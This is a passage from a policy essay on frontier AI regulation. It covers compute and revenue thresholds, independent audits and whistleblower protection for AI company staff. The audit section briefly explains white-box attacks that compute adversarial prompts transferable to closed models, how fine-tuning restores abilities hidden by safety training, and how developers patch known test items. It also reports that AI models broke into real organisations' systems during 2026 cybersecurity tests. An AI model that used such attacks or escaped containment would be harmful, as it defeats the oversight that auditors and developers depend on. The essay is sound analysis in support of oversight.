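Developers also now use much more compute after the initial training. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only that first stage, known as pre-training, because later adjustment usually took about 1% as much compute. That advice now looks dated because of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and developers reward successful attempts. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a chart on which reinforcement learning used about as much compute as pre-training. SB 53 expressly counts reinforcement learning,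 and the EU's recital covers activities meant to improve a model before its release. Regulators can therefore include this compute, although the simple formula no longer gives the full total.

Compute used to run a model is harder to count. A model can often solve more difficult problems by producing a long chain of reasoning or making many attempts. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warned that this might make a model below a threshold as powerful as one above it. The effect has limits, since a GPT-4-level model probably could not make good use of 100,000 times its normal compute. A threshold that included the compute used to run a model would depend on each user's behaviour as well as on the model, so a developer could no longer tell before release whether the rules applied. A second, lower threshold for training compute might help, but it would also cover many harmless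 models.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model, typically takes less than 1% of the compute that pre-training does. Someone could therefore make a published model more dangerous without coming near any threshold. The Commission treats a company as the provider of a modified model only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute, which excludes nearly all fine-tuning.

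These objections are strong against using compute to decide how dangerous a model is, but weaker against using it as a first filter, as Heim and Koessler recommended. Under their plan, crossing the threshold would mainly trigger notification and testing, and the test results would determine most of the safeguards. EU law similarly imposes extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, whatever their content. Wrongly including a harmless model makes its developer pay for some tests, while missing a dangerous one may mean that nobody examines it in time. A low threshold with light duties is therefore easier to defend than a high threshold with strict ones.

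A compute threshold also has to catch new dangers early, and it may still do this reasonably well. When GPT-4 was current, Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argued that the most advanced language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. If a dangerous ability first appears in a very large model and only later in small ones, a threshold gives governments some warning, though it cannot keep the ability from spreading afterwards.

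### How many models cross each line

When negotiators chose 10^25 in 2023, GPT-4 was one of very few models above it. By mid-2025, the research organisation Epoch AI had identified more than 30. Such counts are estimates because many companies do not publish their training compute.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 165 models would exceed 10^25 by the end of 2028 (likely range 103 to 306) and 81 would exceed 10^26 (45 to 148). It also forecast that the number of new models above each threshold would grow every year. An evaluation unit of 36 people could not examine 165 models very thoroughly, though many would be old or similar to one another by then.

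Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. Training compute for leading models was increasing about fourfold a year when Heim and Koessler wrote, a rate that multiplies it by ten in about 20 months, so a threshold meant to follow the most advanced models should rise. But as training methods improve, a given level of capability needs less compute. A threshold meant to catch every model that could help somebody make a biological weapon should therefore probably fall, which would increase the number of regulated developers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) expected progress in both hardware and software to erode many forms of compute governance over time.

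A relative threshold would keep the workload steady. A rule covering only models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far would apply to about 14 to 16 new models a year between 2025 and 2028, according to the same forecast. Hooker proposed a similar threshold that would adjust each year to the models released, alongside an index of several measures of risk. However, a model could drop out of scope because a competitor had trained a larger one, even though it had become no safer.

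### From the model to the company

SB 53 treats a company as a frontier developer if it trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, and requires it to publish basic information about the model. If the company and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, it must publish and follow a safety framework too. The earlier SB 1047 also had a dollar threshold, but its $100 million test applied to the cost of the model rather than the size of the developer.

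A revenue test mainly protects small companies from the cost of compliance, one of the main objections to licensing. Revenue is also easier to verify than compute, and a company is unlikely to give up sales to avoid publishing a safety framework.

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan made a broader argument for regulating the company in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Many of the relevant precautions concern a company as a whole, including its security, its testing procedures and how its staff use unreleased models. One developer may train dozens of related models, distil some from others and keep the most capable for internal work. A rule that applies to the company covers all of this without a dispute over where one model ends and the next begins. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested using a company's annual spending on AI research and development as the trigger, for example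 $1 billion.

Their spending test avoids a weakness in the revenue test. Safe Superintelligence, a company co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised billions of dollars by 2025 without selling a product. A company like that could train a frontier model and still escape the fuller duties under SB 53. But a spending test would miss an efficient developer that matched the leaders cheaply, or a group that modified a published model for a few thousand dollars, so measuring a company's size cannot replace testing what its models can do.

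Most American companies that train frontier models and clearly exceed $500 million in revenue signed the commitments in Washington or Seoul. SB 53's fuller duties therefore apply to much the same companies as the pledges did, though they will also cover any new competitor that grows large enough.

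## Independent audits, which the texts mentioned but did not require

Someone has to check whether companies above a compute or revenue threshold perform their legal duties. In 2023 and 2024, frontier developers mostly checked themselves. In the May 2023 survey, 98% of respondents had supported audits of models before deployment. But the White House commitments, the Seoul commitments and the UK menu only mentioned outside experts, and none required an audit.

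In 2026, Illinois passed a law that requires the largest frontier developers to undergo an audit every year, and six companies told the White House that they would use outside auditors.

### Different kinds of outside check

People use the word "audit" for activities that answer quite different questions. Suppose a company's safety framework rules out releasing any model that gives a novice serious help towards a biological weapon. Outsiders could check on this in at least five ways:

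- Red teaming: attackers try to trick the model into giving this help. If they succeed, the company knows it has a problem. If they fail, a better attacker might still succeed.
- Outside evaluation: biologists from another organisation give the model a fixed set of problems and measure how much it helps.
- Model audit: an auditor compares results like these with a stated expectation, such as a score above which a model counts as dangerous.
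- Governance audit: an auditor examines the company, including who decides on releases, what records they keep and whether managers have reasons to ignore bad results.
- Audit of compliance with the company's own framework: an auditor checks whether the company ran the tests it had promised and acted on the results.

In *Auditing large language models*, Mökander and colleagues (2023) argued for combining governance and model audits with audits of the products that other companies build on a model. The product audits would have to continue after release, because nobody can foresee every use of a general-purpose model. They also distinguished compliance audits, which compare a company or model with a fixed standard, from risk audits, which ask open-ended questions about what could go wrong. They thought compliance audits alone were unlikely to give enough assurance, because there was no settled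 standard for language models in early 2023.

A company's own framework can partly fill that gap by giving the auditor a written standard to apply. But because the company sets that standard, a developer with a lax framework could pass easily while a stricter rival failed.

Of these five checks, the companies promised only red teaming in Washington. In Seoul, they added outside evaluations "as appropriate". They also agreed to explain how outsiders were involved, "if at all", and a promise of compliance audits would have been compatible with that agreement.

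### What a duty to undergo audits would add

Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, compared 13 audit systems outside AI, on subjects such as nursing homes, organic food and company accounts. They warned that an outside audit may be hard to distinguish from a company auditing itself if the company chooses and pays the auditor, decides what the auditor sees and need do little about the findings. Their evidence suggests what a real duty would have to settle:

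- A standard. Nearly all the systems had specific rules for auditors to apply. An auditor can more easily decide whether an advertising platform breaks one provision of a housing law than answer the question "Is there bias?"
- Independence. In a two-year randomised trial, environmental auditors reported more accurately when a common fund paid them instead of the firms they inspected. Car owners who can choose their inspector tend to choose a lenient one.
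- Access. Every third-party system gave auditors some access to confidential information. One study found that the accounting firm PwC had missed major violations when it monitored companies, partly because managers screened the information and interviews beforehand.
- Publication. HireVue, which sells hiring software, controlled how the results of its audit reached the public and made people sign a nondisclosure agreement to read them.
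- Consequences. A company can ignore a report unless somebody has the power to make it fix the problem, fine it or delay a release.

Raji and colleagues found that third-party auditors needed some form of accreditation wherever the audited company chose and paid them. They also saw benefits in having a regulator choose the auditor. An oversight board for AI could require auditors to rotate between companies and stop them from selling other services to the companies they audit. Arthur Andersen earned consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts, and Enron overstated its profits by $1.5 billion.

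Researchers disagree about how closely auditors should work with developers. Mökander and colleagues thought audits worked best when the two collaborated, because developers have much of the necessary expertise and equipment. Raji and colleagues were warier. They described a "cooperative audit" in which Pymetrics, another hiring-software company, helped frame the auditors' questions and so made the auditors less independent. A reasonable compromise is for the developer to help the auditor understand its systems without influencing the questions or the conclusions.

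### How much an auditor needs to see

Anyone with an account can test a chatbot by typing in questions. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argued that auditors need much more access than this.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it can reveal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black-box | The ability to send inputs and read outputs | Test scores, and any failures that testers manage to provoke |
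| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | Weaknesses that attackers can find by following those probabilities |
| White-box | The weights, the model's internal activity and the ability to retrain it | Failures that stronger attacks expose, hidden abilities and some of the causes of bad behaviour |
| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documents and the company's own test results | Harmful data, shortcuts in development and how the company responded to warnings |

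An auditor with black-box access can prove that a failure exists by producing an example, but cannot rule out others with any finite number of questions. The auditor also cannot tell whether the model refused a dangerous request or a separate filter blocked it. A developer that knows the test questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying flaw.

White-box access lets an auditor calculate which changes to a prompt would push the model most strongly towards a forbidden answer. These prompts often look like gibberish, so people would be very unlikely to find them by trial and error. Researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by calculating them on an open model and then trying them on the closed ones.

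Safety training may hide a dangerous ability without removing it, and further training on a small number of harmful examples can bring it back. An auditor who can retrain a model can therefore estimate what thieves could do with stolen weights, which is difficult to learn just by asking the model questions.

An auditor might also look inside the model. Casper and colleagues gave the example of checking whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. A black-box auditor can only compare the answers the chatbot gives conservatives and liberals. A white-box auditor would have stronger evidence that the chatbot treats the two groups alike if its internal activity did not distinguish between them at all. Casper and colleagues acknowledged that methods for reading internal activity were still imperfect, so this benefit was less certain than the others.

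Outside-the-box access, which includes the company's records, matters most for governance and compliance audits. Auditors can use these records to see what the company knew before a release and how it responded, and to focus on risks the company has not tested.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more emphasis on the advantages of simple queries. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and points out that this access shows how a system would behave in practice, works for any type of model and carries less risk than deeper access. This is compatible with most of what Casper and colleagues argued, since a minimum need not be enough. Queries may be enough to check a claim about a chatbot's accuracy, but they cannot show whether managers ignored a warning from their staff.

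In October 2023, the UK Government had already suggested giving outside evaluators more than the ability to query a model. Its options included letting them retrain the model, compare it with related models and test its filters separately.

### Why companies limit access

Casper and colleagues wrote that, as far as the public knew in early 2024, outside audits of the most advanced models had relied on black-box access and limited documentation. Companies have several reasons, of varying merit, for not giving auditors more.

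Security is the strongest reason to limit auditors' access to a model. The UK Government warned that letting evaluators download a model would increase the chance of theft or a leak, and suggested that evaluators might have to use an interface that prevents copying. Casper and colleagues replied that a better interface could let auditors run white-box tests on the developer's servers without taking the weights away. They admitted that this was still a research problem, because some test results could help a user reconstruct the weights. The alternative is to bring auditors into a secure room at the company, much as international inspectors visit nuclear facilities.

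The same precautions would protect trade secrets, together with confidentiality agreements and professional rules like those for financial auditors. Casper and colleagues added that a company's employees may be more likely than auditors to pass on what they know, because competitors regularly recruit them. But an auditor who works for several developers learns secrets from all of them, so those rules would need to be strict.

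Cost is a weaker reason not to require audits of the largest companies, since they can afford to train frontier models. On-site audits are expensive, and requiring them of everyone could exclude smaller developers, which is a good argument for a revenue threshold.

Companies may also worry about audits because a thorough one can expose poor risk management, damage a company's reputation and provide evidence for a lawsuit. In 2021, while lobbying the EU over its AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than access to its source code. Casper and colleagues called the claim unsubstantiated.

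A further objection arose in 2026, when AI models broke into the systems of real organisations during cybersecurity tests, including some that involved outside evaluators. Such tests can do harm if the model is not contained, and each additional testing organisation is another place where containment might fail. This is a good reason to demand secure test environments and perhaps to limit who runs the most dangerous tests, but not to avoid audits altogether. An auditor can review a company's records, including its arrangements for containing a model under test, without running the model.

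### Whether auditors could have done the work in 2023

The UK Government was probably right to call the market for third-party audits "currently nascent" in October 2023. Casper and colleagues still found no widely adopted norms for AI audits in January 2024. But the government also predicted in the same document that the market would grow "as more organisations implement the practice". If so, a promise to commission audits would have helped create the auditors that companies lacked.

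Mökander and colleagues thought that methods for auditing models needed significant changes, but that existing governance auditing practice could apply to the companies. So in July 2023 the seven companies could have promised an outside review of how they made and recorded release decisions. By the Seoul summit they were promising to write safety frameworks, and auditors would soon be able to check compliance with those.

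The immaturity of auditing methods reasonably explains why the companies didn't promise model audits, but it explains the lack of governance and compliance audits much less well. Bargaining explains those omissions better, since companies have obvious reasons to avoid having outsiders judge their conduct. The evidence for this is indirect, because nothing public shows that any company rejected a clause requiring these audits. Companies' responses to legislators' audit proposals are more informative.

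### Outside checks in Europe and the American states

The European Commission published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts, in July 2025. Developers can sign it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests. They do not need the independent tests if the model is at least as safe as a comparable model whose risks they have already shown to be acceptable, or if they looked for a qualified evaluator early enough and could not find one.

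The second exception accounts for an immature market by excusing companies from outside evaluation only when no evaluator is available, an excuse that becomes harder to use as the market grows. The Code is less strict about the company itself, requiring outside assurance of a developer's risk procedures only as appropriate. A developer can also decline to sign, as Meta did, and show that it complies with the Act another way.

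SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required audits. An early version of New York's RAISE Act would have too, but the clause was removed. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) found that neither New York nor California, whose law is SB 53, required independent audits. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026), however, reported that New York required a single audit when a developer first became large enough for the law to apply. Davis Wright Tremaine's account is more likely to be correct, because Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* also describes the Illinois audit requirement as the first of its kind.

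Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. Its audit requirement covers any company that meets the compute and revenue tests for SB 53's fuller duties. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying if that is later, the company must hire an independent third party to audit it every year. The law sets rules on the auditor's competence and conflicts of interest, which include financial conflicts according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

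The auditor checks whether the company complies with the law's requirements for its safety framework, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* lists what a framework must cover, including the company's thresholds for catastrophic risk, its safeguards, its use of outside evaluators, the security of model weights and the risks of using models internally. The company sets the thresholds itself. An auditor can find that it failed to follow its framework, but the law gives the auditor no separate limit on how dangerous a model may be.

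The full audit report goes to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general, and the public gets a redacted summary, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $3 million per violation. That is a small sum for a company with revenue above $500 million, so the publicity may matter more than the fine. An unfavourable audit does not by itself stop the company from releasing a model.

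TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that the law would make private auditors reach "highly subjective determinations". The criticism is fair where auditors must judge whether safeguards are adequate, but less so where they only check whether a company ran a test it had promised. Anthropic supported the bill, and OpenAI called it "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws in the country".

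The companies' support suggests that they accept some outside judgement, but the legislature had changed the bill in ways that suited developers. According to the Daily Herald, amendments delayed the start from 2027 to 2028 and made clear that private citizens could not sue under the law. Others clarified the auditors' qualifications, the content of the audit and the protection of confidential information, after concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the state's emergency management agency and a group called Secure AI. Strict audits would have needed most of those clarifications too, so Anthropic's requests do not show that it was trying to weaken the bill.

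Two California bills focused on auditors. SB 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have the state approve private organisations to check developers' safety practices. Certification by these organisations would be voluntary. AB 1405, from Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and would let people report auditors' misconduct. Neither bill would require frontier developers to commission audits, but both would make it easier to find a trustworthy auditor, which an annual audit requirement alone does not guarantee.

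### Outside auditors in a voluntary accord

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to having evaluators from an independent organisation work inside it. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed the White House commitments in 2023, did not sign the accord.

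Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out the four layers of oversight that the companies agreed to. Each company monitors its models, including for attempts to break into other systems. An internal team checks that the controls work, an independent auditor or evaluator assesses them again, and a committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

This is much firmer than a promise to draw on outside experts, but the company defines what the auditor checks. The test, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, is whether controls "are operating as intended", so weak controls would pass if they worked as the company had designed them.

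The accord is also vague about most of what a legal duty would settle. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord sets no single testing method, although the companies say they will meet to establish standards. Each company finds its own auditor, the four layers do not include publishing the auditor's report, and the companies face no penalty for breaking their commitments.

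| Measure | Who is subject to outside checks | Who does the checking | Against what | Force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories with models that pose systemic risk | Qualified independent evaluators, with two exceptions | The model's systemic risks | Voluntary to sign, but a way to show compliance with the AI Act |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | An independent third party, every year | The law's requirements for a safety framework | Compulsory from 2028 |
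| California's SB 813 | Developers that seek certification | Private bodies approved by the state | The conditions for certification | Proposed in 2025 |
| White House accord | Six signatories | An outside auditor or evaluator | The company's own controls | Voluntary |

Avani Desai (2026), who runs the assessment firm Schellman, noted in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An evaluator might have helped design the controls it was judging, or might agree to leave the most serious risks out of its review. Her firm sells AI audits and would benefit from demand for accredited auditors, but the evidence that Raji and colleagues collected from other industries supports her concern.

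The accord also helps test the explanations for what was missing in 2023. Companies promised outside audits before any law required them to and before they had agreed on a standard, so neither legal form nor immaturity can have made such a promise impossible earlier. Immaturity may still have made it less attractive, since there were fewer evaluators in 2023 and less experience with frontier models. The companies were also under more pressure by September 2026. Illinois had already made audits compulsory for the largest developers from 2028, and the year's security breaches had made it harder to argue that companies could check themselves. A promise made under that pressure fits the bargaining explanation well.

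Without waiting for Congress, companies could also have promised in the accord to pay auditors through a common fund, to let someone else choose the auditors, or not to release a model until the auditor had reported. Only a law, however, could make a company keep these promises when they became inconvenient.

Embedding evaluators in companies could solve much of the access problem, because they could see internal documents and follow a model's development from the start. But it might make independence harder to maintain. Raji and colleagues cited an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits in which monitors were more lenient towards companies they had inspected before. Credit-rating teams were less accurate when they dealt directly with clients. Rotating evaluators would reduce this risk, but they would lose some of the knowledge that makes them useful. Studies of rotation in financial auditing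 have had mixed results. Having a regulator or a common fund pay the evaluators might be a better safeguard.

By early November, Desai was still calling on the signatories to agree on minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts and independent review of auditors' work. Outside that group, she saw progress in a service announced by the American accountants' professional body and AIUC, a certification organisation. It combines a standard examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. The service could give auditors useful experience, but testing agents is a narrower task than judging whether a frontier developer should release a model.

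## Whistleblower protection, which companies could have promised by themselves

Some of a company's staff already see records that an auditor would have to request. The people who test a model know whether the results were worrying and what their managers did about them. Whether they tell anyone outside the company depends partly on what might happen to them afterwards. A company can protect them through its own contracts and policies, but none of the commitments of 2023 and 2024 included a promise to do so.

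### Dangers that break no law

Suppose an engineer in California found in July 2023 that a new model gave novices serious help towards making a biological weapon, and her managers planned to release it anyway. If she had told a government official and been fired for it, she would probably have had little protection, because releasing the model would have broken no law.

California protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of a law or regulation. Federal law has no general rule for private companies. Congress has passed separate protections for subjects such as securities fraud, nuclear safety and aviation, which help an AI worker only if her complaint fits one of them. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch pointed out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026) that the risks that worried AI staff often weren't illegal yet. The ordinary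 laws did not help employees who reported such risks.

Some places have broader rules. New York protects workers who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if no law is broken, and Illinois has done the same since 2025. British law covers reports that someone's health or safety is likely to be endangered, which could help staff at Google DeepMind in London. Legislators already had these models for protecting workers who report lawful dangers. But OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, where California's narrower rule applied.

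Research in 2023 mentioned the problem only briefly. Anderljung and colleagues explained the idea in one sentence. Their proposal would protect anyone who gives "safety-critical information" to the relevant authorities, so it covers dangers that break no law. In October 2023 Bengio, Hinton and colleagues listed whistleblower protection among the things regulators should require, along with model registration and incident reporting. Neither paper specified who should qualify or what a dismissed employee should get.

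Only one respondent to the May 2023 survey had suggested the idea, so the drafters of the White House commitments could easily have overlooked it. The Seoul commitments came seven months after the Bengio paper, so their drafters had less excuse for leaving out whistleblower protection.

### What a company can promise and what needs a law

A company can take several steps to protect whistleblowers without legislation. It can promise not to punish staff who raise safety concerns. It can leave non-disparagement clauses, which forbid people to criticise the company, out of its contracts, or exempt safety concerns from them. It can also give staff an anonymous way to reach the board without going through their managers.

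A company's promise to protect whistleblowers is least dependable when the company considers the whistleblower a nuisance. American employers can usually fire people for almost any reason, and a company can often rewrite its internal policies when it likes. Fired employees then have to show that they were fired for their report, while the employer holds most of the evidence.

Sayidali and colleagues described a dispute of this kind. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said her dismissal was unrelated to her objection and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, and other staff may conclude it is safer to keep quiet.

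A law can require an employer that fires a whistleblower to prove that it had another reason. It can also let a court order the company to reinstate the employee and pay damages, and it can void contracts that forbid reporting. A company could put some of these terms in a contract, as many union agreements do with reinstatement, but a law also binds companies that would never offer them.

The legal-form explanation therefore accounts for the missing remedies but not for the missing promises.

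### The insider threat programme

The White House text did contain a promise to watch staff more closely. Companies would limit access to unreleased model weights to people whose jobs required it, and set up "a robust insider threat detection program" like those that protect their most valuable trade secrets.

The security case for guarding against insiders is strong. Nobody can recover model weights once a thief has copied them, and an employee with legitimate access is an obvious person for a foreign government to recruit. In March 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with stealing AI trade secrets while secretly working with Chinese companies. They alleged that he had started uploading files in May 2022, more than a year before the White House announcement.

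A security programme that looks for unusual downloads and contacts with outsiders may also flag an employee who is collecting evidence of a suppressed test result. OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said the document was a harmless set of ideas that he had sent to outside researchers for comment, and that managers had been angry about his warning to the board that OpenAI was poorly defended against foreign spies. OpenAI denied that the warning led to his dismissal.

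Companies could have reduced this conflict with one more sentence, promising not to treat a report to a public authority as an insider threat. This would have weakened security very little, since an employee can report a test result without copying the model's weights.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "right to warn"

On 17 May 2024, four days before the companies signed the Seoul commitments, Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. They were not allowed to mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose vested equity, a stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, had refused, putting nearly $2 million at risk, according to Sayidali and colleagues.

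Sam Altman said the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so, and that he had not known about the clause. Vox then published company documents from April 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI had told former employees it would not cancel their equity and had released most of them from the non-disparagement terms.

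Once the terms became embarrassing, OpenAI dropped them within a few days, without needing a new law. The documents also show that when OpenAI signed the White House commitments, it had a private reason not to promise that staff could criticise it freely. This is better evidence for the bargaining explanation than most of what is public about the other proposals, but it does not show that anyone suggested such a promise and was refused. Officials may well not have known about the agreements, since the people who signed them could not talk about them.

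Two weeks after the Seoul announcement, on 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Their confidentiality agreements were so broad, they wrote, that staff could not speak up about the risks they saw. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or retaliate for such criticism by withholding vested equity.
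2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support open criticism and let staff raise concerns publicly or with any of those bodies, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

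The letter called on companies to make these promises, not on legislators to pass a law, so its signatories evidently thought voluntary commitments could help. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline. A hotline run by the company meets only part of the second principle, because the letter also called for a way to reach people the company does not employ.

In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, that OpenAI's agreements had discouraged staff from reporting to federal authorities. An SEC rule forbids companies from obstructing reports of possible securities violations, so the whistleblowers had a legal basis for their complaint. They would not have had that basis if they had complained that a model was too dangerous to release.

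### Leaks and trade secrets

The fourth principle is the hardest for a company to accept, because the employee decides when the other processes have failed. An employee who has lost an ordinary argument about a release date might publish details that help competitors, or instructions for bypassing a model's safeguards. Companies also need staff to discuss a model's weaknesses candidly, and they may write less down if any colleague can publish what they write.

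The signatories accepted part of this. They wrote that once an adequate anonymous process existed, staff should use it first, and that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily. The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 takes a similar approach. It protects people who go public if they first reported to an authority that took no appropriate action in time, or if the danger to the public is imminent. A company that finds the fourth principle too broad could adopt those conditions.

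Reporting to a regulator is less risky than publishing, but regulators can also leak. Anderljung and colleagues proposed that authorities collect only information they clearly need, delete it on a fixed schedule and show it to few officials. They proposed this for company disclosures, but the same precautions would suit reports from staff.

Trade secrets are a weaker objection to confidential reports. Since 2016 American law has protected people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, if they do it solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. But like the whistleblower laws, that protection does not cover reports of dangers that are legal. A company could fill this gap by promising not to sue over confidential safety reports to an authority.

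### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, was the first state law on frontier AI to protect whistleblowers at the companies developing it.

Most of the law concerns what developers must publish, including reports on new models. The largest companies must also publish a safety framework and review it every year. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties for each violation by a large developer.

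SB 53's whistleblower section applies to every frontier developer, including those below the $500 million revenue threshold. It protects "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

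The second ground fills the gap in ordinary law by covering dangers that are not necessarily illegal. But the danger must be a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An employee who thinks that a chatbot is worsening its users' delusions would therefore need another legal basis.

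If a developer retaliates, the employee can ask a court for an injunction and recover legal fees if she wins. She must first show that her report contributed to the company's action against her. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. That rule could decide a dispute like the one over OpenAI's safety executive.

Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must send monthly updates to the person who made a report and pass the reports to officers and directors every quarter. This channel is close to the board channel in the "right to warn" letter, though the company still runs it.

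The law's main weakness is that it defines a covered employee too narrowly. The engineer who found the biological danger would be protected if risk assessment was her job. A colleague on another team who saw the same results would have to rely on ordinary law, and so would a contractor, though the vetoed SB 1047 would have included contractors. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments to SB 53 had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted.

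SB 53 also helps people outside its definition, so "illusion" goes too far. The law made it illegal for a large developer to ignore its own safety framework, so California's general rule on reporting violations can now protect an employee in any job who reports such a violation. Laws that turn safety practices into duties widen ordinary whistleblower protection even if they do not mention employees.

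Other states have had mixed results. Utah's HB 286, a frontier AI bill from Republican legislator Doug Fiefia, would have given whistleblowers a right to sue. It cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the Trump administration called it "unfixable" in a letter, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The administration objected to the whole bill, so the letter is weak evidence of its views on whistleblower protection.

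### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley, the Republican chairman of the Judiciary Committee, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. In his office's *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, he said restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements discourage AI staff from going to the government. He also argued, in a statement from Senator Coons's office (2025), that whistleblowers help Congress keep pace with a fast-moving industry.

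The bill is broader than California's SB 53. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), it would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their role. They could report breaches of federal law, security flaws that might let someone steal AI technology, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger to public safety. Unlike SB 53, the bill does not require the danger to threaten dozens of people.

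Under the bill, a worker who suffered retaliation could get the job back with double back pay, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. Legal 500 reports that workers would have six years to bring a claim. The bill offers no reward for reporting, whereas the SEC pays some people who report securities fraud.

Grassley's bill had supporters in both parties but made little progress. In June 2025, 22 groups wrote to Bill Cassidy, chairman of the Senate committee responsible for the bill (Senator Grassley's office, *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). Only one of the committee's 23 members had cosponsored it, according to LegisLetter's page. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block (KUNC, *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work*, 2026). Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two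 AI safety bills that month (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Grassley's may have been one of them.

The bill was still pending on 5 November and will lapse with the old Congress unless it passes first.

A larger House proposal also included whistleblower protection. Section 113 of the draft in *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Representative Trahan's office, 2026) would forbid retaliation against AI whistleblowers. The draft would also override state laws on model development for three years, which critics said would take away states' power to pass stronger rules, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*. The sponsors later split the draft into separate bills. In September, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of them had reached the House floor.

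The main safety provisions went into the FRONTIER Act, which, according to Broadband Breakfast, would stop states from imposing duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. That list does not obviously cover how a company treats its staff, so SB 53's whistleblower protections might survive even if Congress overrode the rest. The risk to state law may also be shrinking. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a new version by Representative Lori Trahan that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one.

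### Europe's directive and the AI Office's channel

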